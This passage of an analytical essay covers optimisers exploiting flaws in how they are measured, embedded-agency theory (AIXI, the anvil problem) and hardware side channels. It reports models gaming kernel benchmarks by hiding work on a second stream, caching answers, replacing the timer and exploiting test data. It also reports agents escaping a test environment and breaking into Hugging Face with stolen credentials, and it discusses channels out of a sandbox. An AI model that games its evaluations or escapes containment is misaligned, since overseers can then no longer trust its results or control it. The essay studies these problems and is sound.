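$$R \, \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Backpropagation supplies the second factor, which concerns only the model. $R$ can be any number, including a time measured on a real chip. Suppose that a model usually writes ordinary programs that score 1, but occasionally writes one that scores 18. Training will make the second kind more common, whether the extra points came from a better algorithm, a badly placed timer or a quirk of the silicon.

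### Searches for faster GPU code

AI developers now run this kind of training on real hardware to produce faster kernels, which are the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU. A benchmark typically checks that a kernel's answers are correct and then times it.

A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that the timer in a widely used benchmark measured only the main stream. Some kernels that a model wrote during training put their work on another stream, so the timer stopped before the work was done. Of 250 kernels, 82 used this loophole, which produced a false 18-fold overall speedup.

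At NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of their submissions for cheating. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that newer models also took advantage of the test data. The function ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so a kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 simply returned its input, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. The two teams' examples include the following:

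| What the kernel did | Why this scored well | Level exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it later | The timed runs repeated the same calculation | Test procedure |
| Returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the checker looked at it | The timed run included no calculation | Test procedure |
| Replaced the function that reports elapsed time | The benchmark trusted the replacement | Software environment |
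| Calculated with 16-bit numbers and converted the result to 32 bits | The checker tolerated small errors | Number format |
| Returned the input of ReLU unchanged | No test input was negative | Test data |

Every trick in the table, as well as the one with the second stream, would also work on a simulated GPU with perfect transistors, so none of them depends on hardware physics.

Cheating was only part of the reason these benchmarks overstated progress. Zhang's team added tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs, and made the comparison fairer by running the existing software with a faster standard setting. GPT-5.5's average speedup then fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, meaning its code was slower on average than the existing software. On problems dominated by matrix multiplication, the faster setting had a larger effect than the new tests.

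Stronger models may cheat less because they can solve more of the problems properly, and *Kevin* (2025) gives some support for this. When a small model could rarely write a correct kernel, copies of the reference solution were probably the only outputs that earned any reward, so training reinforced them. The developers then switched to a stronger model, which still cheated sometimes by rewriting the easy operations and leaving the slow ones untouched.

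A stronger search can also find leaks that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon of the game *NetHack*. It stayed on the first level, ate a hallucinogenic mould and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which the scoring program accepted. Earlier methods had not found this trick, and the researchers who discovered it suspected that their method succeeded because it explored more thoroughly. Greater ability therefore makes a leak less necessary but easier to find, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

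### A physical effect that such a search could reach

The time a kernel takes depends partly on physics. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* that the numbers in fixed-size matrices notably changed how much power a GPU used to multiply them. Ujeniya, in a university-hosted blog, shows that this can affect speed, because a GPU lowers its clock frequency when it gets too hot. The same multiplication was slowest with random numbers and fastest when every number was the same.

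Suppose a search could choose how to arrange a neural network's weights in memory. Many arrangements give the same answers, but some might draw less power and so run slightly faster. This effect could meet all four conditions. The search would time the arrangements on a real GPU, small savings in power would produce small gains in speed, the effect would recur, and it would probably carry over to other GPUs of the same model. This is a prediction, but it seems more likely to be the first case than anything resembling Rowhammer.

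Some benchmarks already make leaks harder to exploit. *SOL-ExecBench* locks the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz to make its results repeatable, which should also remove most of the reward for running cool. It clears a cache before each timed run and gives the kernel new memory addresses. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests kernels inside a complete AI framework and runs the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't alter. Better software checks of this kind could make physical effects relatively more useful to an optimiser by blocking easier ways to gain points. But a search that can reach either a false speedup of 374 times or a real one of 2% would gain little by relying on heat.

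### Has a trained AI system exploited its hardware?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a trained AI system using a physical effect in its computing hardware without being directed to. The fusion controller acted on a real machine, but it used coils that the researchers had given it to control, not an unknown property of a chip. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to *AI Safety* (2026), they used software flaws and stolen credentials.

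Dharna and colleagues' example of a search that exploited its own hardware is the evolved radio, which Bird and Layzell described in 2002. The evolved circuits are few, and people retell them because they are strange, so they can't show how often optimisers find and use leaks. The kernel experiments provide better evidence of frequency because they count all the attempts, but they concern leaks in software. The general tendency is therefore well supported, but its extension to the physics of ordinary computers still rests mostly on argument.

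The lack of cases is only weak evidence against that extension. An engineer will investigate a kernel that returns wrong answers or runs 374 times faster than expected, but a kernel that gives correct answers and runs 2% faster because it keeps the chip cooler would look like ordinary good work.

### Selection and planning

Selection needs no model of the physics and can use an effect that nobody understands, as it did in Thompson's circuit. A planner chooses among possible actions by predicting their results, so it can deliberately use only effects that its predictions include.

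A planner can find a leak without a series of small improvements leading to it. The people who turned Rowhammer into an attack had to complete several steps, from finding a useful cell to corrupting a page table. These steps are worth nothing until the last one succeeds, so a blind search would not favour the early ones, but the attackers could see in advance how the steps fitted together.

Language models that write kernels combine the two methods. A model may suggest a second stream because it has learned from text how streams work, and training then makes the suggestion more common if it scores well. Such models can also use knowledge of physical devices to plan. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlling a robot arm that had no force sensor. The model moved the arm in small steps and treated a change in joint effort as a sign of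 contact. The robot reports joint effort as an ordinary measurement, so this isn't a leak, but a model could use a side effect of a computer in the same way if it had learned about that effect. A planner that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it would never include Rowhammer in a plan, however many steps ahead it searched.

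## What does an agent miss when it models itself as a program?

A planner also runs in memory that can change without a write. If its model omits this, the planner can be wrong about itself as well as about the world. This gap is widest in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of general intelligence that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends an action, a symbol from a fixed list, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program can simulate, and those with shorter programs start with more weight. For example, a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. If the next percept has a probability of 1/16 under the shorter program but is certain under the longer one, the odds become two to one in favour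 of the longer one.

Let $\xi$ be the weighted average of all these hypotheses. With $m$ steps to go, AIXI chooses the first action in

$$\max_{a_1} \sum_{e_1} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \xi(e_1 \dots e_m \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_m)\,(r_1 + \dots + r_m)$$

where $a_i$, $e_i$ and $r_i$ are the action, percept and reward at step $i$. The double bar separates the percepts, which $\xi$ predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given.

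No environment in this formula ever produces an action. Each later "max" also assumes that AIXI will still be working at that step and will choose the best action. The reference page *Anvil Problem* notes that this assumption stays in place even when events would predictably destroy or change the machine running the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game.

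Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in an online comment that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". One of its hypotheses might predict a reward for this, and none could include the anvil changing how AIXI computes.

AIXI could learn that anvils crush computers. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, it could even predict the output of a sensor pointed at the cells that store its memories. But it would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt those memories.

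Destruction is less clear-cut than alteration. In models of this kind, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the gap represents the chance that the interaction ends. AIXI can therefore give some weight to a future in which no more percepts arrive. But the formula doesn't represent a future in which percepts keep arriving and a damaged AIXI chooses badly.

Nobody seems to have proved that AIXI would drop the anvil. Hutter suggested that a person could watch AIXI and lower its rewards as it began to lift one. That might work for anvils, but the trainer would have to think of every other danger too. AIXI would have no reason to connect being punished for lifting an anvil with a danger like a failing power supply.

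*Anvil Problem* also mentions a possible repair, which redefines what AIXI does after an action it did not choose. AIXI recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step, while its percepts show what its body actually did. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near its processor, and AIXI chooses "left" but sees its arm move right. It can learn that magnets have this effect, and infer that an anvil would garble its actions permanently. If the engineers start with harmless tampering, AIXI would probably learn to protect its hardware. But AIXI would still assume that it chose correctly and that the error happened between the choice and the arm, so it could not account for a bit flip inside the calculation.

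Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct change, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts actions and percepts by the same rules instead of taking the actions as given. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back as a percept. Rescaling the probabilities so they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. They don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would produce the adversary's sequences.

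### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write that theories of rationality usually describe an agent that is larger than its environment and can hold an exact model of it. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and is made of the same materials. It can't store a complete model of the world, because that model would have to include a full copy of the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper from the same project, adds that such an agent can't treat itself as indivisible, because it has parts that the rest of the world can change.

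The correct description of the world may therefore be missing from the agent's hypotheses. AIXI has this problem despite its large set of hypotheses, because no program can compute AIXI's choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of two AIXI agents that meet. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither agent's true environment is among its hypotheses.

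An agent can predict well without the true hypothesis if it has another that predicts well. If a hypothesis starts with weight $w$, AIXI's total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that hypothesis's error by at most $-\log_2 w$. For a weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits over the agent's whole life. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that without the true hypothesis, the agent may estimate hidden causes badly and its beliefs may oscillate forever.

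After a hardware fault, an agent needs to consider hidden causes. Suppose a fault makes a stored total 4,096 too high, but all of the agent's hypotheses assume perfect memory. The agent has to blame a software bug, a bad input or human tampering, and more evidence will only make it more confident in whichever of these wrong explanations fits best.

An agent that also stores a more accurate model of itself still has a problem, because its models at different levels can contradict each other. For example, Rowhammer is impossible according to the ISA but possible according to a circuit model. Demski and Garrabrant observe that such contradictions may be harmless, since high-level models are understood to be approximate, or may show that one of the models needs revision. Limited processing power forces the agent to use the cruder models most of the time, so it has to decide when to switch to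 a more accurate one. They present this as an open problem.

An agent that waited for an obvious contradiction before switching to the circuit model would miss silent hardware errors. It would do better to switch when it sees a condition that can be described in the high-level model. For example, it could switch whenever a program is about to access one small region of memory hundreds of thousands of times, though somebody would have to know about Rowhammer to write that rule.

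### Connecting thoughts to transistors

An agent with a perfect circuit model could still fail to apply it to itself. It might know that a neutron can discharge a memory cell, and know that it believes a valve is shut, without recognizing that this belief is stored in such cells.

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "naturalized induction" for the general problem of learning models of the world that include the learner. They credit Caspar Oesterheld with the observation that "mental stuff" and "physics stuff" are of different types. An agent could have knowledge of itself from introspection, hypotheses about the physical universe, and a bridging hypothesis that links the two.

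For the valve, these could be:

- Introspection: the variable `valve_shut` is 1.
- Physics: a certain capacitor holds 25 femtocoulombs of charge.
- Bridge: `valve_shut` is 1 whenever that capacitor holds more than 12.5 femtocoulombs, and 0 otherwise.

The agent can now work out that losing 13 femtocoulombs of charge would make it believe the valve was open, even though the valve had not moved.

The bridge does the same job as $R$, the translation from physical states to abstract ones. An engineer can establish $R$ from outside with a circuit diagram and a voltmeter, but the agent has to learn its bridge from the inside, and the bridge can be wrong. For example, the operating system may have moved the variable to another page, or the manufacturer may have replaced the row with a spare. The agent also stores the bridge in the kind of memory it describes, so a bit flip could corrupt the bridge.

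Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that this is the right structure, and doubt that babies learn this way. Still, it shows that AIXI's model of the world has a slot for the agent but lacks a description of what fills it.

### Knowing the source code is not enough

Consider a more realistic agent that has its complete source code and an exact copy of the ISA's specification. It can predict its own decisions by running its code on imagined inputs, so it seems to have the self-knowledge that AIXI lacks. But it treats the processor as perfect. This leaves out three things:

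- Physical causes can change its computation.
- Its computation has physical effects besides its official output.
- Physical effects can carry information into it.

An agent may be unable to catch a hardware error by checking its own work. Suppose its code opens a relief valve when the pressure exceeds 100, and a defective core wrongly evaluates 103 as less than 100. Repeating the comparison on that core won't reveal the error, and neither will rereading the source code, which is correct.

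Physical effects outside the official output matter most to an agent that is keeping a secret. Schneier on Security's *Side Channels Are Common* (2024) describes research showing that the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from computations. The leakage can survive the compression used in internet calls, so an attacker doesn't need to be near the computer or run code on it. An agent that kept a key secret by never printing it could still be leaking it to everyone on the call. Its memory accesses might also be flipping bits in another program's data.

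### Can information get in the same way?

David A. Dalrymple (davidad) argues in *Side-channels* that information gets out of a computation much more easily than it gets in. An attacker outside a computer can use any physical instrument, while an attacker inside a deterministic function has only the function's inputs. If $y = f(x)$ and the computer calculates $f$ correctly, then $y$ is the same wherever the computer is, so it can't reveal anything about the surroundings that $x$ doesn't.

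He wants AI developers to use this, for example by training a system for a narrow task, such as playing Go against itself, on data that contain no facts about virology or human psychology. They would also have to use error-correcting memory and keep the system from accessing clocks, networks and random numbers. In his view, the system would then have no way to learn those facts, however capable it was.

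Several people in the discussion disagreed, for different reasons. The forum member β-redex, in *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, gave Spectre as an example of an inward channel, since the sandboxed program learns the secret. Davidad replied that Spectre needs a source of nondeterminism, such as a timer, which his sandbox would not provide. β-redex doubted that anyone could find and remove every such source, especially when AI training runs on many processors.

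Another commenter suggested that Rowhammer could replace the missing clock, though without claiming that this exact attack would work. The program would insert an instruction between its memory accesses and check whether bits still flipped. On the DDR3 module that needed 139,000 activations within 64 milliseconds, flips could occur only if each pass through the loop took less than about 460 nanoseconds. The program would therefore get some information about how long the instruction took, and could use this rough clock to try Spectre again.

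A third objection was that rounding errors reveal how a computer adds up a list, and so hint at its design. Davidad thought most of these details were so natural that alien computers would share them, but his critic answered that each design choice adds a few bits of information. These hints are part of $f$ and, like the rounding in OpenAI's linear network, don't depend on physics.

Cosmic rays are a physical channel, for which davidad cited a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. He put the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at one to three million device-hours, which gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults in the whole run. Any bits that entered this way would be close to random.

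The first part of this reply is too optimistic for larger runs because it counts only memory faults. Silent data corruption also interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 several times. The second part is stronger. An agent might infer from errors on a marginal core that the room was warm, since temperature affects such errors, but it is hard to see how it could learn anything about viruses from them.

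One commenter called the argument circular, because ruling out nondeterminism rules out the leak by definition. That is a fair criticism of the logic, but the conclusion is still informative. On a deterministic and correct computer, physical causes could neither alter the agent's computation nor carry information into it, but the microphone would still pick up what leaks out. Better hardware and stricter software can therefore make it harmless for the agent to leave those two influences out of its model, but not to leave out its own physical effects.

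Davidad doesn't claim that existing laboratories meet his conditions, and he concedes that no hardware is free of faults. He worries more that a fault could change the agent than that the agent could learn something from it. In his worst case, a sign bit flips in the part of a trained system that represents its goals, which could make the system pursue the opposite of those goals.

### Is the boundary an abstraction too?

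All these arguments assume a definite line between the agent and the rest of the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that the line is itself an abstraction. In his view, there are only atoms interacting with other atoms at a fine enough scale, and the division into agent and environment appears at a coarser one.

Wentworth's account of abstraction starts with how information is lost over distance. To predict how a star affects another one far away, an astronomer needs only the first star's mass, momentum and position, because noise in the space between them wipes out other details, such as the motion of its plasma. Wentworth treats a computer the same way. If a program calculates 5 × 12 + 3, the person at the screen sees 63 and learns nothing about the voltage in any one transistor.

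Let $X$ be all the physical details of the agent, $Y$ those of the distant world, and $s$ and $t$ functions that reduce them to summaries. The boundary is valid if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid s(X)) \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \mid Y) = P(X \mid t(Y))$$

Once one side's summary is known, further details about that side don't change predictions about the other. Wentworth calls the agent's summary its actions and the world's summary its observations. An agent may therefore not know its own observations exactly, because noise can distort them before they arrive. The boundary between agent and world can also move, so a person's could be at the eye or at the optic nerve without changing the summaries much.

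Rowhammer violates the second equation. Suppose the agent keeps its data in row 101 and another program uses row 100. The agent's summary of that program consists only of the messages the program sends. In one case the program reads row 100 once, and in another it activates the row a million times between refreshes. If it sends the same messages in both cases, the summary is the same, but the agent's data is likely to change only in the second.

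Wentworth could reply that two adjacent rows are not far apart, so his proposal never implied a boundary between them. This seems right, so Rowhammer limits the proposal but doesn't refute it. Rowhammer also shows that distance in this sense has little to do with geography. The author of a web page may live on another continent while the page's code runs from the same memory chip that holds the agent.

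Noise also protects less against someone who chooses the details, because they can repeat a tiny effect until it matters, as Rowhammer attackers do. Wentworth allows for something similar when he says that what counts as "far away" depends on the available sensors, since a listener with a sensitive microphone is effectively closer than one without.

The agent could add activation counts to its summary, draw the boundary around the whole memory module, or leave unused rows around its data so that the old summary becomes adequate again. To choose among these, it has to find two situations that look the same in its summary but affect it differently, which it can't do by examining the summary alone.

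## How much of its own hardware must an agent model?

An agent can protect its data by counting memory accesses or leaving memory rows empty, but every precaution takes time or memory, and so does working out which precautions matter. The agent could leave its hardware out of its model, add a small probability of error to the model, switch to a more detailed model when something looks wrong, or keep a physical model of its hardware running all the time.

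### Leaving the hardware to the engineers

The argument for modelling none of the hardware is that engineers can make errors so rare that the agent has better uses for its time. In the discussion *side channels input versus output*, davidad points to blockchain smart contracts, programs that many computers run separately and that must give the same result on each. He thinks AI developers could make training equally deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed. But his claim is about what an AI system can learn about the outside world, and he also wants error correction, so "model nothing" goes somewhat further than he does.

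*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) offers a more general defence, in reply to critics who say that complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, ignores the messier kinds of computation found in nature. It argues that all scientific theories are approximate, and that anyone who rejects the best theory's conclusions has to explain why. By that standard, an agent should trust the ISA until somebody identifies the physics that interferes with it.

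Hochschild and colleagues call it a "fiction" that processors either work or stop. A deeper problem is that somebody has to model the hardware even if the agent doesn't. Engineers replace failing processors and install defences against Rowhammer, and an agent that ignores its hardware depends on them to keep doing so. An agent that rents its own computers, chooses its own processor settings or runs unattended for years has taken over part of their job.

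### A one-in-a-billion error

An agent could keep the abstract model and add a constant probability $p$ that any given result is wrong. This is a possible position, not a theory from a named author, but engineers do something similar when they rate chips in FIT.

Suppose $p$ is one in a billion, and acting on a wrong result would cost a million units. The expected loss is

$$10^{-9} \times 10^{6} = 0.001$$

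A check that uses one unit isn't worthwhile, even if it catches every error, because it uses 1,000 times as much as it saves on average. It would be worthwhile only if more than a billion units were at stake. The agent can therefore ignore its hardware in nearly everything it does.

But over ten million such decisions, the expected loss adds up to 10,000 units. Checking every decision would cost ten million units, while a single test of the processor might cost 1,000. If the errors come from permanent defects and the test finds 80% of them, it would prevent 8,000 units of loss.

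The average error probability can also be misleading, because defective cores concentrate the errors in a few machines. Suppose one machine in 2,000 makes all the errors. Its error probability is then two in a million, and its expected loss per decision is two units, so the one-unit check is worthwhile only on that machine.

### When the failures are not random

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls a computer with random errors "Murphy's computer". He calls the one that security engineers face "Satan's computer", a phrase he borrows from Anderson and Roger Needham. On Satan's computer, $p$ depends on the attacker as well as the hardware. If an attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of forcing an error in the decision above, the expected loss rises from 0.001 to 100 units, even with the same memory chips. The check becomes worthwhile once the chance of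 a successful attack exceeds one in a million.

An attacker can also exploit the agent's rule for when to check. With $p$ fixed at one in a billion, the agent checks a decision only if more than a billion units are at stake. An attacker who knows this can force errors worth 999 million units each without triggering a check.

The agent's own search can have a similar effect with no attacker involved. Suppose the agent scores a billion plans and acts on the best one, and each score has a one-in-a-billion chance of being corrupt. Suppose also that one corrupt score in ten is higher than any correct one, perhaps because a high exponent bit has flipped. The chance that a corrupt score wins is

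$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-10}\right)^{10^{9}} \approx 9.5\%$$

If acting on the wrong plan loses a million units, the expected loss is about 95,000, even though each calculation is as reliable as before. The agent can remove most of this risk by recalculating the winning plan's score before acting, which takes one extra calculation instead of a billion. This may not work on a defective core, which could produce the same inflated score again.

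Recalculation also fails when the arithmetic is right but the model omits something. Suppose the agent can save power by lowering its processor's voltage, which makes errors more likely. If $S(a)$ is what it saves by choosing setting $a$, and $L$ is the cost of an error, it should maximise

$$S(a) - p(a)\,L$$

If the agent treats $p$ as constant, the second term is the same for every setting and doesn't affect the choice. The agent will then pick the lowest voltage available, where the chip makes the most errors. To avoid this, it needs a small model of its hardware that describes how $p$ changes with voltage.

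### Switching models when something looks wrong

The agent could keep details of its hardware out of its everyday reasoning and consult them only when it sees evidence of a fault. Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI leave open when an agent should make this switch, so this is also only a possible position. The best argument for it is that it saves effort. Facebook's engineers, for example, read assembly code to find their defective core only after files had gone missing.

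Suppose a result fails a check, and the agent thinks a software bug is 20 times as likely as a bad core. It reruns the program on another machine and gets the right answer. A bad core would always produce this pattern, but a bug might do so only one time in 20, for instance if it depended on timing. The two explanations are now equally likely. If a second failure follows the same pattern, a bad core becomes 20 times as likely as a bug, and the agent has good reason to consult its circuit model.

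This reasoning works only if the agent gave bad cores some probability to begin with and somebody notices a failure. An agent that leaks a secret through timing sees nothing unusual. With Rowhammer, the first useful bit flip may give an attacker control of the whole computer, including whatever the agent would treat as evidence.

### Keeping a physical model at all times

An agent that maintained a physical model of its hardware at all times could foresee problems. It could rule out the low-voltage plan, flag a program that hammers a few memory rows, and account for the possibility that a nearby microphone might pick up its calculations. None of the works discussed here argues that an agent should maintain a full model of this kind, and there is a strong objection to doing so.

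Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." For example, a model that used one byte to record the charge in each memory cell would need eight times as much memory as it described, because a byte takes up eight cells. The extra memory would need a model too. Running the model would also disturb the hardware, since each update activates a row of cells and produces heat.

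A summary is much cheaper. A four-byte counter for every 8-kilobyte row would take up only 0.05% of memory.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only approximately. Someone who has worked out different consequences can then offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose overall. An attacker who has studied a chip more thoroughly than the agent may have a similar advantage, even if both use the same equations.

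The useful part of a standing model is therefore probably small. It could be little more than the warning rule suggested earlier for intense use of a few memory rows, extended to cover low voltage, high temperature and a stranger's program running on the same chip.

### Can an agent test its own hardware?

A self-test runs on the hardware it tests, including the instruction that compares the result with the expected answer. If a defective core always finds two numbers equal, it will pass every test that ends with such a comparison.

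Repeating a calculation guards well against transient errors but not against permanent defects, and repeating a test has the same limitation. Suppose one core in 1,000 is defective and a test catches 80% of the defective ones. A core that passes has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being defective. If a second run caught 80% of the remaining defective cores, the chance would fall to about 1 in 25,000. But if the test missed those cores because its data never trigger their defects, a hundred more passes would leave the chance at about 1 in 5,000.

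A different algorithm can catch some repeatable errors. For example, a program can check that 123 × 456 is 56,088 by using remainders after division by 9. Both 123 and 456 leave a remainder of 6. The product of these remainders is 36, which is divisible by 9, so the correct answer must also be divisible by 9, as 56,088 is. If a flipped bit changes the answer to 56,152, the remainder is 1, which reveals the error. This method catches every single-bit error in the product, because a flip changes the number by a power of two, and no power of two is divisible by 9. It would miss an error that is a multiple of 9, such as 90. The core may also use some of the same circuits for the check and the multiplication, so one fault could affect both.

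Comparing results from separate machines protects against a defect in one core, provided healthy machines give identical answers. But healthy machines may disagree in the last digits if they split a long sum differently among their cores, because the rounding may differ. If the agent tolerates small differences, it will also miss small hardware errors. This is a practical reason to want davidad's determinism, apart from what an AI system might learn.

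Separate machines can still share a cause of failure, such as a compiler or an attacker. They can also all produce the same correct answer while leaking it.

The agent also has to use its own processor to read the other machines' responses, and the processor might misread "disagree" as "agree". Designers can avoid this by putting the decision outside the agent. For example, a valve could open only when two separate machines send the command, so a faulty agent wouldn't need to recognise its own fault. The valve's controller can fail too, but it is much simpler than the agent and easier to test.

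### Could the hardware adapt instead?

People recover from small injuries without modelling their own cells, because the cells do much of the repair themselves. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that this low-level adaptation is a general advantage of living things. Cells, organs and whole organisms all adapt, while most AI systems adapt only in high-level software, which runs on layers that engineers have fixed. One of his examples is a culture of human brain cells that learned to play the video game *Pong* from little experience compared with an AI system.

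Bennett uses "intelligence" to mean how little data and energy a system needs to adapt. He accepts that large language models may be more intelligent than many living things if intelligence is measured by performance across tasks. He limits his claim to the way people usually build AI today, and describes the difference as a matter of degree.

His main theorem, the Law of the Stack, concerns what he calls weakness. A policy is a set of constraints on what a system does, and its weakness is the number of ways the system could add further constraints without contradicting it. Let $W_i$ be the weakness of the policy at one layer, and $W_{i+1}$ the greatest weakness that any correct policy can have at the layer above. His result is equivalent to

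$$W_{i+1} \le 2^{W_i}$$

A lower policy with $W_i$ possible completions gives the upper layer at most $W_i$ basic terms, which have at most $2^{W_i}$ combinations. With three completions, for example, the upper layer has at most eight combinations.

Bennett concludes that a more adaptable upper layer requires a weaker policy in the lower layer, but this follows only when the upper layer is already close to its limit. If $W_i$ is 10, the limit is 1,024, so $W_{i+1}$ could grow from 100 to 1,000 without any change in the lower layer. The theorem doesn't establish how close real computers are to their limits. It concerns how much freedom the lower layer leaves, not whether that layer changes over time, and a fixed instruction set can leave a programmer enormous freedom.

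It is also debatable whether weaker policies are better. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) proves that they are more likely to carry over to new tasks if every possible set of additional correct outputs is equally likely. Under that assumption, each unseen output that a policy rules out halves its chance of success, so a policy that rules out one has a 1 in 2 chance and a policy that rules out four has a 1 in 16 chance. But an agent often knows that some outputs are less likely to be correct than others. If it knows about Rowhammer, it has good reason to rule out activating one row a million times, even if it has never seen the harm this does.

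Fixed layers have advantages too. Psychiatric Times (2026), in a commentary that isn't a reply to Bennett, notes that separating software from hardware lets engineers improve the computation without redesigning the model. It also lists AI's much higher energy use as a possible drawback, which fits Bennett's view. Bennett's doctoral thesis (2025) says that stability allows stacks of layers to "grow tall and complex". Hardware that rewired itself could undermine the software above it, since a proof about a program assumes that an "add" instruction will continue to add.

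Bennett proposes a direct test that keeps the learning method the same and varies whether the hardware can adapt. Until such a test gives clear results, his argument is better support for experimenting with adaptive hardware than for the claim that fixed hardware is what holds AI back. Adaptive hardware would reduce what an agent has to model only if its repairs were dependable.

### Needing a model and being able to build one

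An agent needs a model of its hardware if the model would improve its decisions enough to justify the resources needed to build and use it. Whether the agent can build one depends on the evidence it can get. An agent may therefore need a model it cannot build, or be able to build one it does not need.

An agent can easily learn things about its processor that it hardly needs to know. For example, it can find the size of an unsigned counter by setting it to 1 and doubling it until it reaches 0, which takes 64 doublings for a 64-bit counter.

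The error rate in the earlier calculation is much harder to learn. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, an agent needs about three billion independent results in a row that it knows to be correct. At one a second, that takes 95 years. Temperature and wear would change in the meantime, and the result would still not apply to errors caused by an attacker. In practice the agent has to rely on records from many machines, which somebody else must collect and share.

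Some experiments are also dangerous. An agent can't tell which memory rows are neighbours by reading and writing normally, because many different layouts would return the same data. It could find out by hammering rows and seeing which bits flip, but it would risk corrupting itself unless it used a spare module. Even then, the spare's layout may not match that of the memory the agent runs in.

Outward leaks are the hardest case. An agent with a secret to protect would need to know about a nearby microphone, but on a perfectly deterministic computer, it could not detect one from inside the computation. Somebody would have to tell the agent about the microphone or give it a sensor.
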